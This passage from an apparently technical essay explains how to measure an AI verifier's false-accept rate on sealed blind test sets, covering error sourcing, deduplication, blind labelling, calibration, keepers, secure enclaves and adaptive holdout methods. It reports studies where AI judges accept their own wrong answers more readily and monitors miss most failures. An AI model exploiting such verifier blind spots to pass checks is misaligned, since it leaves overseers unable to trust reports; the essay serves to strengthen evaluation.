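These numbers count only wrong candidates, so the developers have to label more solutions as the generator improves. If the generator gets 80% of problems right, they have to label about 1,170 solutions to find 234 wrong ones, and about 5,900 to find 1,182.

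The developers also have to keep to the plan they chose. Suppose they test 59 wrong solutions, see one false accept, and then add 34 more wrong solutions to switch to the 93-solution plan, which allows one false accept. A verifier with a true FAR of 5% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%.

### Where the wrong candidates come from

Wrong candidates can be the generator's own errors, errors planted in correct work, or wrong solutions written by experts. For a claim about a particular generator, the main test should use that generator's own errors. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Each wrong candidate has its own chance of getting past the verifier, and for some that chance is close to 100%. A generator and a verifier built from similar models may share blind spots, so the generator may often make the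 errors that the verifier misses. Errors from another source contain a different mix, so a verifier that does well on them can still do badly on the generator's errors.

The claim also has to mention any checks before submission, as Han's model shows. In one example, a verifier accepts 30% of wrong candidates on average, and the correlation between two of its verdicts on the same wrong candidate is 0.3. The verifier's FAR rises to 51% on wrong candidates that have already passed once, because the first check removed mostly the ones that are easy to catch. If the generator filters its drafts with a similar model, a test on unfiltered drafts will understate the verifier's FAR. Han has tested this theory only on simulated data.

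Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, provide direct evidence that the source of the errors matters. They had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge all 20,394 wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the others, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

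If a verifier had a FAR of 5% on other models' errors, then with odds ratios of this size, its FAR on its own errors would be between 11% and 31%. This is only an illustration, because these verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, and a verifier with a low FAR may behave differently. All six were also fairly small open models.

Part of the effect could be a general preference for a model's own answers, right or wrong. In another test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 12.0. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. Jin and colleagues did not determine whether shared blind spots, writing style or something else causes it.

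Collecting the generator's own errors is slow because someone has to find them first. It is faster to have a language model pick out solutions that look wrong and have experts check only those, but this can bias the test set. Nie and colleagues built the invalid part of their Putnam test set this way. Three models wrote solutions to Putnam competition problems, GPT-5.5 compared them with the official solutions, and human experts checked those it had classified as invalid. The experts could remove valid solutions that GPT-5.5 had misclassified, but any error that GPT-5.5 had missed never reached the set. Other language models probably miss such errors too, so the measured FAR may be too low. Labelling a random sample of the generator's output avoids this problem.

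The correct candidates in this set are official solutions, so a verifier could get some verdicts right by recognising which solutions a language model wrote. To rule this out, the developers should take the correct candidates from the same generator as the incorrect ones.

Planted errors are much easier to obtain than natural ones, and their location and type are known. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the researchers inserted five errors, one of each type, into every document they tested, 150 in all. They recorded the original text, the altered text and the severity of each error. Testers can use such records to check whether a verifier rejected a candidate for the right reason. Planting errors also ensures that rare but serious mistakes appear often enough to measure. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses planted errors because natural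 ones are hard to control. Each altered argument in its experiment contains exactly one intended error, which the researchers checked by hand.

Planted errors are useful for comparing kinds of mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six vision-language models looked for planted errors in chains of reasoning. They missed 32 to 70% of omissions, 12 to 50% of invented details and 6 to 30% of contradictions. A developer who finds such a pattern knows what to fix, but can't calculate an overall FAR from it without knowing how often the generator makes each kind of mistake.

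Planted errors can also be unrealistic. In early experiments for *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a language model prompted to insert mistakes often made implausible ones or wrote that it was making a mistake. A verifier would easily reject such candidates.

*Checking the Checkers* cites a FAR of 2.0% for one reward model, measured on artificially corrupted answers. A language-model verifier in the same survey had a FAR of 33.6% on a set of mathematics problems. These were different verifiers, so the source of the errors may explain only part of the difference, or none of it.

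The labels of planted errors need checking too, since an alteration may leave the candidate correct. *FormalRx* (2026) deals with translations of mathematical statements into formal language. A language model altered 17,000 correct pairs to produce about 70,000 wrong translations, of which 56,000 compiled. A second model then checked the labels, and about 3,500 more failed. The original text may also contain errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counts it as a false positive when a reviewer finds a real error that nobody planted, so the false-reject rate from such a test is unreliable.

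Experts can write wrong solutions that look more natural than automatically altered ones, and they can target especially harmful mistakes. But they still choose which mistakes to make, so their solutions can't be used to estimate how often the verifier accepts the generator's own errors. The developers should report the FAR for planted and expert-written errors separately from the FAR for the generator's own.

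### Splitting by source and removing near-duplicates

Solutions to the same problem often share a mistake. If some of them are in the development set and others are in the blind set, a rule that the developers write to catch the mistake in the first set will also catch it in the second, and the blind FAR will be too low. The developers should therefore split the data by problem, or by document or author for other kinds of candidates, so that everything from one source is in the same set.

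Identical problems can appear under different names, so the developers also have to look for near-duplicates. Gong and Chen linked two responses if their questions or source texts were identical after normalisation, or if their source texts had a five-word Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85. This is the number of distinct five-word sequences that the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences found in either. They then put linked responses in the same group. In a later test, this search linked 7 of 1,117 new responses to material from earlier tests, and they excluded those 7 from the main analysis.

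A search like this mostly finds copies. A text of 104 words contains 100 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them, which gives a similarity of 95/105, or 0.90. Changing two words that are far apart lowers it to 90/110, or 0.82, which is below the threshold. The search would miss a paraphrased problem, so someone who knows the subject should also look through the closest matches. Gong and Chen note that their groups don't prove that the responses are independent.

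Related candidates also reduce the amount of information in the blind set itself. Suppose each problem contributes *m* wrong solutions, and the verifier's verdicts on two wrong solutions to the same problem have correlation ρ. The variance of the measured FAR is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated solutions, so *n* wrong solutions are worth only

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

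All *n* count in full if ρ = 0, while each problem counts only once if ρ = 1. Han's formula for the correlation between repeated verdicts on one candidate also applies to verdicts on different solutions to the same problem. If α is the verifier's FAR on a particular problem, then ρ is the variance of α across problems divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average FAR.

Three test sets from the studies above show how much this can matter. One is FirstProof-Eval, which Nie and colleagues compiled from solutions to the 20 FirstProof challenge problems.

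| Set | Wrong candidates | Sources | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 20 problems | 49 | 37 | 27 |
| *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* | 42 | 9 problems | 31 | 20 | 13 |
| Gong and Chen, development set | 715 | 171 groups | 542 | 366 | 246 |

The correlations are only examples, and the table assumes that every source contributes the same number of wrong candidates. Uneven groups would usually lower the effective numbers further.

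FirstProof-Eval contains 59 wrong candidates, exactly the number needed to support a 5% upper bound on the false-accept rate if a verifier accepts none of them. However, the candidates come from at most 20 problems. If the developers counted each problem once, still with no false accepts, the upper bound would be 13.9%.

The simplest solution is to use one randomly chosen wrong candidate per problem, so a test set with 59 wrong candidates needs 59 unrelated problems. If problems are scarce, the developers can keep several candidates from each and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. Gong and Chen did this for their accuracy measure, drawing groups at random with replacement 2,000 times. Resampling doesn't work when there are no false accepts, because every resample will also contain none and the upper bound will be zero.

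### Labelling before scoring

As in the kernel audit, the people who assign the gold labels shouldn't see the verifier's verdicts, and they don't need to know which model wrote a candidate. Jin and colleagues assigned their labels only after all verdicts were final. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer and was not given the verifier's verdict or the generator's name. An expert who didn't know these labels then judged 100 of the answers and agreed with the labels on 98.

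Whether 98% agreement is good enough depends on the claim. A few wrong labels hardly matter for verifiers that accept 71% of wrong answers, but they could decide the result when the claimed FAR is 1%. If 2% of the candidates labelled "wrong" are really correct and the verifier rightly accepts them, the measured FAR will be about 2% even if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Two disagreements in 100 are also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 6%.

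The opposite mistake, labelling an invalid solution as valid, hides false accepts. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, a benchmark that PhD-level mathematics experts had already labelled step by step. They changed five labels from valid to invalid, and another expert confirmed the changes. One of these five proofs relied on the false assumption that when a rectangle is divided into smaller ones, every cut runs all the way across. A division into just three rectangles can be a counterexample. The corrections raised the number of invalid solutions from 158 to 163. If a verifier had rejected the original 158 and accepted these five, its FAR would have risen from 0% to 3.1%. Because Nie and colleagues re-examined every solution, they could find labelling errors in either direction.

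Language models that help with the labelling should come from a different model family than the verifier, since shared errors can make the verifier look better than it is. But models from different families aren't necessarily independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judge models together carried only about as much information as two independent ones, and according to Han the nine came from seven families. A majority vote among models is therefore weak evidence for a gold label. Experts should label the candidates themselves or, if a reference answer makes the task easy, check a random sample of labels large enough to support the claim.

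Two people should label each difficult candidate separately, and a third should settle disagreements. All labeling has to be finished before anyone scores the verifier, so that nobody relabels only its apparent errors. The developers can leave out candidates that remain undecidable, but their claim then covers only clear cases, and they should report how many candidates they removed.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

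If the verifier produces a score, the developers also need a threshold, and they shouldn't choose it on the blind set. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for their main results on the evaluation data, but they also show how to choose them on separate data. Their calibration set was 100 valid Putnam solutions to problems outside the test set. Each solution received a score from 0 to 16, the number of votes to reject it. Their own method, OSVerify, proposes specific errors and then votes on each one, and the score is the highest number of votes any proposed error receives.

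Their target was the FRR, with limits of 5% and 10%. Setting the threshold so that exactly 5 of the 100 valid solutions fail would be too optimistic, because the true FRR could easily be higher. They instead set the threshold at the *k*th-lowest of the 100 scores, rejected only higher scores, and chose the smallest *k* for which

Σ C(100, *j*) (1 − τ)^*j* τ^(100−*j*) ≤ 0.10, summed over *j* = *k* to 100

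where τ is the FRR limit. The sum is the largest possible chance that the true FRR exceeds τ. For a limit of 5%, *k* is 99, so at most one valid calibration solution may score above the threshold. For a limit of 10%, *k* is 95, which allows five.

They then applied these thresholds to the test set of 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions:

| FRR limit | Method | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions accepted |
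|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Simple voting | 0/50 (0%) | 58/58 (100%) |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2/50 (4%) | 13/58 (22.4%) |
| 10% | Simple voting | 1/50 (2%) | 41/58 (70.7%) |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3/50 (6%) | 11/58 (19.0%) |

With a limit of 5%, simple voting had to accept everything, because at least two valid calibration solutions had received all 16 votes to reject. The FAR of 61.6% quoted earlier for the same method came from a threshold that Nie and colleagues chose on the test solutions. Some of the difference comes from the safety margin in the calibration rather than from tuning on the test set.

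The calibration limits false rejects but not false accepts. OSVerify met the 5% limit on the test set but accepted 13 of 58 invalid solutions, which gives an upper bound of about 33% on its FAR. This tradeoff suits a search for rare discoveries, where the main concern is losing a valid proof.

To limit false accepts, the developers would calibrate on wrong candidates instead. If they collect 59 independent wrong candidates and accept only scores below the lowest of the 59, they can be 95% confident that the true FAR is at most 5%. A blind test with no false accepts needs the same number of candidates to support that claim, because the calculation is the same. The guarantee holds only if the calibration candidates had no part in shaping the prompt or the model and resemble the candidates named in the claim. The developers still need a separate blind set to check whether the FAR stays within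 the limit.

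## Keeping the set sealed and rationing its use

Once the labels are final, the developers should hand the blind test set to a keeper, someone who has no part in building the verifier and nothing to gain from its result. The test itself then takes five steps:

1. The developers freeze the verifier and give the keeper a hash of it.
2. The keeper and the developers write down the scoring rule.
3. The keeper runs the frozen verifier once on the whole set.
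4. The keeper scores the verdicts by the written rule.
5. The keeper publishes the result, whatever it is.

A hash is a short string computed from a file. If anyone changes one character of the file, the hash no longer matches, so the keeper can confirm that the verifier being tested is the one the developers froze. The hash should cover the prompt, the threshold and the code, as well as the model's weights if the developers have them. If the verifier calls a commercial model, neither side can hash that model, and the provider may change it without changing its name, as seems to have happened with Opus 4.7 in the citation tests. The keeper can then only record the model's name and version and the date. The keeper should also publish a hash of the test set, so that the developers can check later whether any items were replaced.

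The scoring rule specifies the claim, how many false accepts are allowed and how missing verdicts are treated. It should also specify what happens if the connection fails halfway, because language models often give different verdicts on different runs, and a complete second run would give the verifier a second chance to pass.

The last step matters because readers can't interpret a pass without knowing about the failures. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena and then published the top scorer. Suppose a keeper tests 27 graders that each have a true FAR of 5% and make errors independently of one another. If the test plan gives each such grader a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%.

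### What each kind of seal prevents

The simplest way to seal the set is to keep it in a private folder, off the web and so out of training data collected there. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. However, a private folder doesn't stop the developers from opening it whenever they like.

Encrypting the holdout labels makes it harder to look at them on impulse. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, did this in a study of a gate that decides whether to keep a language model's first answer or adopt its revised one. They split each task's questions into equal development and holdout halves and encrypted the holdout labels as soon as they generated them. They fixed the gate's confidence signal in advance and chose its threshold on the development half. They decrypted the holdout labels only after freezing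 the threshold, then evaluated the gate once.

Chen and colleagues describe the encryption as a safeguard against the analyst's temptation to peek. It wouldn't stop a determined analyst, since the team apparently held the key and many of the questions came from public benchmarks with published answers. It also didn't cover the choice of analysis, and the team chose its main measure after studying an initial batch of results. The team recorded its plans under dated tags in version control but never posted them publicly, which it concedes is weaker than public preregistration.

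Developers can also have the test set encrypted so that only the labellers can decrypt it, as in ease.ml/meter, a system built by Hubis and colleagues. The system assumes that labellers and developers don't communicate outside it, for instance by emailing the file.

An outside evaluator goes further by running the test as well as keeping the set. This works well when the verifier is a rule or a test suite, which the developers can hand over. It is harder when the verifier runs on the developers' servers, because the developers can read every candidate the evaluator submits. The evaluator then has to rely on a contract or a promise not to keep logs. If the verifier is a prompt for a commercial model, the developers can hand over the prompt, but the model's provider still receives the candidates. Providers rarely give evaluators a copy of the model, because the weights are valuable and could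 be dangerous if misused.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a way around this problem. Google DeepMind and its partners tested a Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Not even the company that operates the computer can read the contents. Trask and colleagues describe how such a test works:

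1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties request a signed hash of the software inside and compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. The model's owner uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out secret passages, but the system checks that these call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
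5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested it on prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on private prompts about harmful content in a local context. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial had used only public assets, so neither side had confidential material at risk.

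The technical report contains no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can run but not that it changes any result. The seal was also incomplete. Some of Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what was running, so the evaluators still had to trust Google, which owned the model and operated the cloud.

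| Seal | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private folder | Leaks through the public web | The developers open the folder |
| Encrypted labels, key with the developers | Accidental or impulsive looks at the labels | The developers decrypt early or work out the labels from the items |
| Encrypted set, key with the labellers | The developers opening the set alone | A labeller passes the items on |
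| Outside evaluator | The developers holding the set or choosing when to run it | The candidates reach the developers' or a provider's servers during the test |
| Secure enclave | Either side reading the other's assets during the test | Flaws in the hardware or in code that nobody could inspect |

For a verifier, the candidates would replace the prompts. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra computing is under 5%, and they found that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. An enclave would be excessive for a small team's grader, but it may suit a vendor whose customers want to test its verifier on confidential work. Somebody still has to count the runs, because an enclave can run the same test fifty times.

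### When the verifier fails

Suppose the test has 234 wrong solutions and allows 6 false accepts. A grader that accepts 13 fails, with a measured FAR of 5.6%. The developers will want to read those 13 solutions, which may show them the grader's most useful errors, because their own data didn't lead them to fix these.

They may read the 13 items, but the set then becomes development data, and a second run on it can't support the claim. Testing on only the remaining 221 would be worse, because the grader has already rejected all of them. The next claim needs fresh items.

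The developers can plan for this before the first test by randomly dividing their reserve into several sealed batches, again keeping all solutions to one problem together. They can leave later batches unlabelled until needed, as long as the same people then label them by the same rules. This saves work if the grader passes early.

More batches also give a grader more chances to pass by luck. If a grader with a true FAR of 5% has a 5% chance of passing each of three tests, its chance of passing at least one is 14%. To keep the total at 5%, the developers divide that 5% among the batches, as the union bound allows. Hubis and colleagues use the same division to calculate how much data it would take to test every version on a fresh set.

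| Sealed batches | Error probability for each | Wrong candidates per batch to certify a FAR of 5%, with no false accepts allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 72 | 144 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 80 | 240 |
| 5 | 1% | 90 | 450 |

A good grader would often fail these strict plans. To give a grader with a true FAR of 2% a 79% chance of passing each test, each of the three batches needs 326 wrong solutions, with up to 8 false accepts allowed. That makes 978 in total, over four times the 234 that give it about the same chance in a single test. The 5% needn't be split equally between batches. A team that expects to pass at the first attempt can give the first batch most of it, but has to decide this before the first result.

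### Pass or fail, and nothing more

The developers can use a single batch for several attempts if all they learn each time is that the grader failed. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes this for scientists who want to explore their data before choosing a hypothesis. Preregistration, which means committing to a hypothesis before collecting data, is statistically sound but rules out such exploration. An ordinary holdout set allows exploration but is valid for only one use.

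The method works because every result before the first pass is a failure, so the test set tells the developers only how many versions have failed. In principle, they could list in advance what they would build after each failure, so the union bound applies as it does to versions fixed before testing. Three attempts on one batch of 326 wrong solutions therefore carry the same 5% limit as three attempts on separate batches totaling 978.

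The keeper must not reveal the number of false accepts. A team that hears "9, with 8 allowed" might adjust a threshold, while one that hears "60" might start again, so the next version would depend on the test items. The developers also have to find the cause of the failure in their own data and stop after the first pass. A pass certifies that the FAR is within the limit but doesn't measure it. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest using a further holdout set for the final figure, and that journals could act as keepers for scientists.

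### Thresholdout and overfitting meters

Thresholdout, the method by Dwork and colleagues, gives out more information but still protects the holdout set. The developers may study their development set freely and can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each version of the verifier, it does the following:

1. It computes the FAR on the development set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it confirms the development figure and reveals nothing else.
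3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added.

With a threshold of 3 points, developers whose grader had a FAR of 4% in development and 5% on the holdout set would only get confirmation of the development figure. If the rates were 1% and 6%, they would get a figure near 6%, with noise added. The noise hides the influence of individual items, so the developers can't fit later versions to them. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

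The guarantee depends on how often the developers overfit. Each noisy answer from Thresholdout uses up part of a limited budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, as long as the number of noisy answers grows no faster than the square of the number of holdout items. The development and holdout sets must also come from the same population. If the holdout candidates are harder, the FARs will differ for every version, and the budget will run out even if nobody has overfitted.

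Dwork and colleagues also propose SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a score exceeds a given value. If nearly all the answers are confirmations, the few that aren't form a short record that reveals little about the set. Nakkiran and Błasiok call SparseValidate essentially the complement of their own method, which can handle many failures but only a few passes.

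Hubis and colleagues designed ease.ml/meter for developers who read their errors, as verifier developers usually do. The developers specify how much error they can tolerate, and the system calculates how many validation and test items they need. They have full access to the validation set but never see the test set. For each new version, the system shows one of five signals, each representing a range of the gap between the validation and test error rates, and an upper bound on how far the test result may be from the truth. The developers can replace the validation set when the gap gets too large, and they need to supply a new test set when the system can no longer guarantee the bound.

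With five possible signals, developers learn much less than they would from an exact error count. Over 26 versions, the signals could lead them to about 4 × 10¹⁷ different versions. A union bound over all of these requires about 8,800 wrong candidates for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, compared with about 36,000 in total if each version is tested on a fresh set. Few teams have even 8,800 labelled wrong proofs.

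### The Ladder and its one-bit version

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, deal with competitions in which entrants submit again and again to a public leaderboard. They don't try to give an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. The organiser chooses a step size η and then, for each submission:

1. computes its error rate on the hidden labels;
2. publishes that rate, rounded to a multiple of η, if it is lower than the published best by more than η;
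3. otherwise repeats the published best.

Suppose η is 1 point and the best published FAR is 6%. If a new grader has a measured FAR of 5.4%, the developers still see 6%. If its measured FAR is 4.7%, the published figure drops to 5%. The developers never see small lucky fluctuations, so they can't build on them.

The published rate can't fall by more than η more than about 1/η times, which limits the number of possible histories. After *k* submissions scored on *n* items, Blum and Hardt's theorem says that

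P(leaderboard error > ε + η) ≤ exp( −2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) log(4*k*/η) + 1 )

With the best choice of η, the error shrinks roughly as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so the number of submissions, *k*, hardly matters. The error of a leaderboard that publishes every score can grow with the square root of *k*. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that needs no step size and publishes only statistically significant improvements. When they attacked it and an ordinary leaderboard in an experiment, the ordinary one soon became inaccurate, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. On files from a real Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the Ladder's ranking didn't differ significantly from Kaggle's.

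The theorem's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 50 submissions and 5,000 items, the best choice of η gives a margin of about 18.5 points at 95% confidence. Stronger protection also fails if one team can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a keeper should count all of a team's submissions together.

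Bertran and colleagues limit the keeper's answer to a single bit: the keeper scores each version and tells the developers only whether it beats the best so far. Before the first query, the keeper and the developers fix the maximum number of queries, *T*, and the maximum number of improvements. The test ends when either limit is reached.

The first version always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The history up to the *j*th improvement is then fully described by where the other *j* − 1 improvements fell among the remaining *T* − 1 queries. This allows at most

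*N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1)

histories, and the union bound gives the margin for the version that made the *j*th improvement:

margin = √( ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / (2*n*) )

Here δⱼ is the share of the error probability set aside for that improvement. For 50 queries and at most 7 improvements, an equal split of 5% gives each a share of 0.71%. The seventh improvement has C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possible histories. The margins are then:

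| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin with 5,000 items | With 1,000 items | With 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 5.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points | 6.9 points | 15.4 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 8.8 points | 19.7 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 10.5 points | 23.5 points |

With 5,000 wrong candidates, looking at the set 49 more times only doubles the margin. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the intervals were narrow enough to confirm that the best classifiers had improved on earlier ones. But with 200 wrong candidates, a grader with a measured FAR of 5% could have a true FAR of 28%.

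These margins are too wide for error rates near zero, and Bertran and colleagues use a tighter formula that can halve them. But even if the seventh version accepts none of the 200 wrong solutions, an exact calculation over the 14 million histories gives an upper bound of about 10% on its FAR, compared with 1.5% for a single sealed test with the same result. To certify a FAR of 5% with no false accepts, the seventh version would need 418 wrong solutions, while a single sealed test would need 59. Rationing answers makes a large set last longer, but it can't make up for having too few items, and it gives no protection once the developers have read them.

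### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct labels they can't see. Nie and colleagues could correct five labels in Hard2Verify only because they could read the solutions. In a sealed set, such errors may remain until the keeper opens it. If 5 of the 234 "wrong" solutions in the grader's test are really correct, a good grader that accepts them uses up five of its six allowed false accepts and will probably fail for reasons its developers can't discover.

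After a failure, the keeper can ask experts who don't know the verdicts to review the false accepts mixed with a random sample of the other solutions. Any corrections should apply to later batches, or to a result published alongside the original, since changing the original score would break the scoring rule. Once a batch is no longer needed for testing, the keeper can publish it in full so that others can check the labels and the earlier result.

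Readers also have to trust the keeper, who could show items to a favoured developer or quietly allow a second run. A published hash lets readers detect whether an item was replaced, but not whether it was leaked. A keeper who depends on the developers for income has a reason to be lenient, so a report should include who paid for the test and how many runs the keeper has made on the set, including for other customers.

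It's unclear whether this secrecy makes a test set last longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and the differences between them could be due to chance. To measure this, they divide the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but having experts select the items seemed to help.

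Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, however. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from 7% to 93%, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. Saturation also differs from leakage, because even a perfectly sealed benchmark will saturate once models become good at the task. It may then be useless for ranking them, but a blind test set that every grader passes can still support an upper bound on each grader's FAR.

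## What a blind false-accept rate says once the verifier is in use

People who rely on accepted work need to know how much of it is wrong. A blind FAR can't tell them this by itself, because the answer also depends on how often the generator is right. If a share *q* of the candidates is correct,

wrong share of accepted work = (1 − *q*) × FAR / [ (1 − *q*) × FAR + *q* × (1 − FRR) ]

Suppose the grader of mathematical solutions has an FRR of 10% and receives 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are correct. It accepts 180 of the correct ones. With a FAR of 5%, it also accepts 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 18% of the 220 accepted solutions are wrong. With a FAR of 20%, it accepts 160 wrong ones, so 47% of the 340 accepted solutions are wrong.

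| Candidates that are correct | Wrong share of accepted work at a FAR of 1% | At a FAR of 5% | At a FAR of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 18% | 47% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 81% |

A development FAR can easily lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the team will skip human review if at most 5% of accepted solutions are wrong. Its development FAR is 1%, and 20% of the solutions are correct, so it expects 4.3% of accepted solutions to be wrong and drops the review. If the blind FAR is 5%, nearly one in five accepted solutions is wrong. The same mistake would do little harm with a generator that is right 80% of the time, because the percentage of accepted solutions that are wrong would be far below the limit at either FAR.

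The team can also start from its limit on the wrong share and calculate the FAR it needs. A limit of 5% requires a FAR of at most 1.2%. To support that with 95% confidence, the team would have to test 252 wrong candidates and see no false accepts. A cautious team would put the upper bound on the FAR into the formula instead of the measured rate.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Developers also use verifiers to measure generators, and they often report the share of a generator's candidates that a verifier accepts as if it were the share that is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why this raw pass rate is biased, using a judge with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%. A generator that is right 20% of the time then has an expected pass rate of 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time has an expected pass rate of 87%. False accepts inflate the pass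 rate for weak generators, and false rejects lower it for strong ones.

Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two ways in which a candidate can pass:

pass rate = *q* × (1 − FRR) + (1 − *q*) × FAR

Solving for *q* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

*q* = (pass rate − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

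If the FAR in this formula is too low, the corrected figure is too high by

(1 − *q*) × (true FAR − assumed FAR) / (1 − assumed FAR − FRR)

If a verifier has a true FAR of 5% and an FRR of 10%, a weak generator that is right 5% of the time will have a pass rate of 9.25%. Correcting the pass rate with the blind FAR gives the true accuracy of 5%, but correcting it with the development FAR of 1% gives 9.3%, almost twice the true accuracy. Scoring more candidates doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from using a FAR that is too low and not from chance.

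The denominator, 1 − FAR − FRR, measures how well the verifier separates correct from wrong work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when it is small, the correction becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a judge monitoring transaction agents in production caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Such a judge may report almost no failures whatever the true rate is. The paper suggests having people label about 200 conversation turns before attempting a correction.

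The same reasoning applies to pass-or-fail decisions about a generator. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a generator's share of wrong outputs is below a limit α, using a small set with human labels and a large set that only the verifier has judged. They convert the limit into one for the share of outputs that the verifier rejects:

α′ = FRR + (1 − FAR − FRR) × α

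They then subtract a safety margin. For 95% confidence it is

1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/*n* + α² × FAR(1 − FAR)/*w* + (1 − α)² × FRR(1 − FRR)/*c* )

where the verifier judges *n* outputs and the human-labelled set contains *w* wrong and *c* correct ones. Suppose the limit is 25% wrong outputs, and the verifier accepts 1 of 20 wrong outputs and rejects 8 of 80 correct ones in the labelled set. The converted limit is 31.3%. With 10,000 further outputs, the margin is 4.7 points, so the generator passes only if the verifier rejects fewer than 26.6% of them.

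The margin allows for chance variation in the two error rates but not for tuning. If developers had tuned the verifier on the labelled set until its FAR looked like 5% when it was really 20%, a generator at exactly the 25% limit would pass roughly 37% of the time instead of 5%. Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate set for choosing the verifier, or a correction for the number of verifiers compared. When the verifier is weak, testing the human labels directly is more likely to certify a good generator than their test is.

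### When the generator or the context changes

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured how much a FAR depends on the generator by keeping the verifiers fixed and changing the generator. Three language models judged code patches that 35 versions of a coding agent had written for the same 250 software issues, and the projects' own tests supplied the gold labels.

| Verifier | Median FAR across 35 agents | Lowest | Highest |
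|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% | 69.0% |

On the same issues, the verifiers accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Some of the gold labels are doubtful, since another model's verdict contradicted them for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most of the verifiers had accepted. But adjusting for such disagreements lowered the average false-accept rates by only 2 to 4 points and left the link with agent strength almost unchanged. The study is observational, so it can't show that greater skill itself causes the false accepts.

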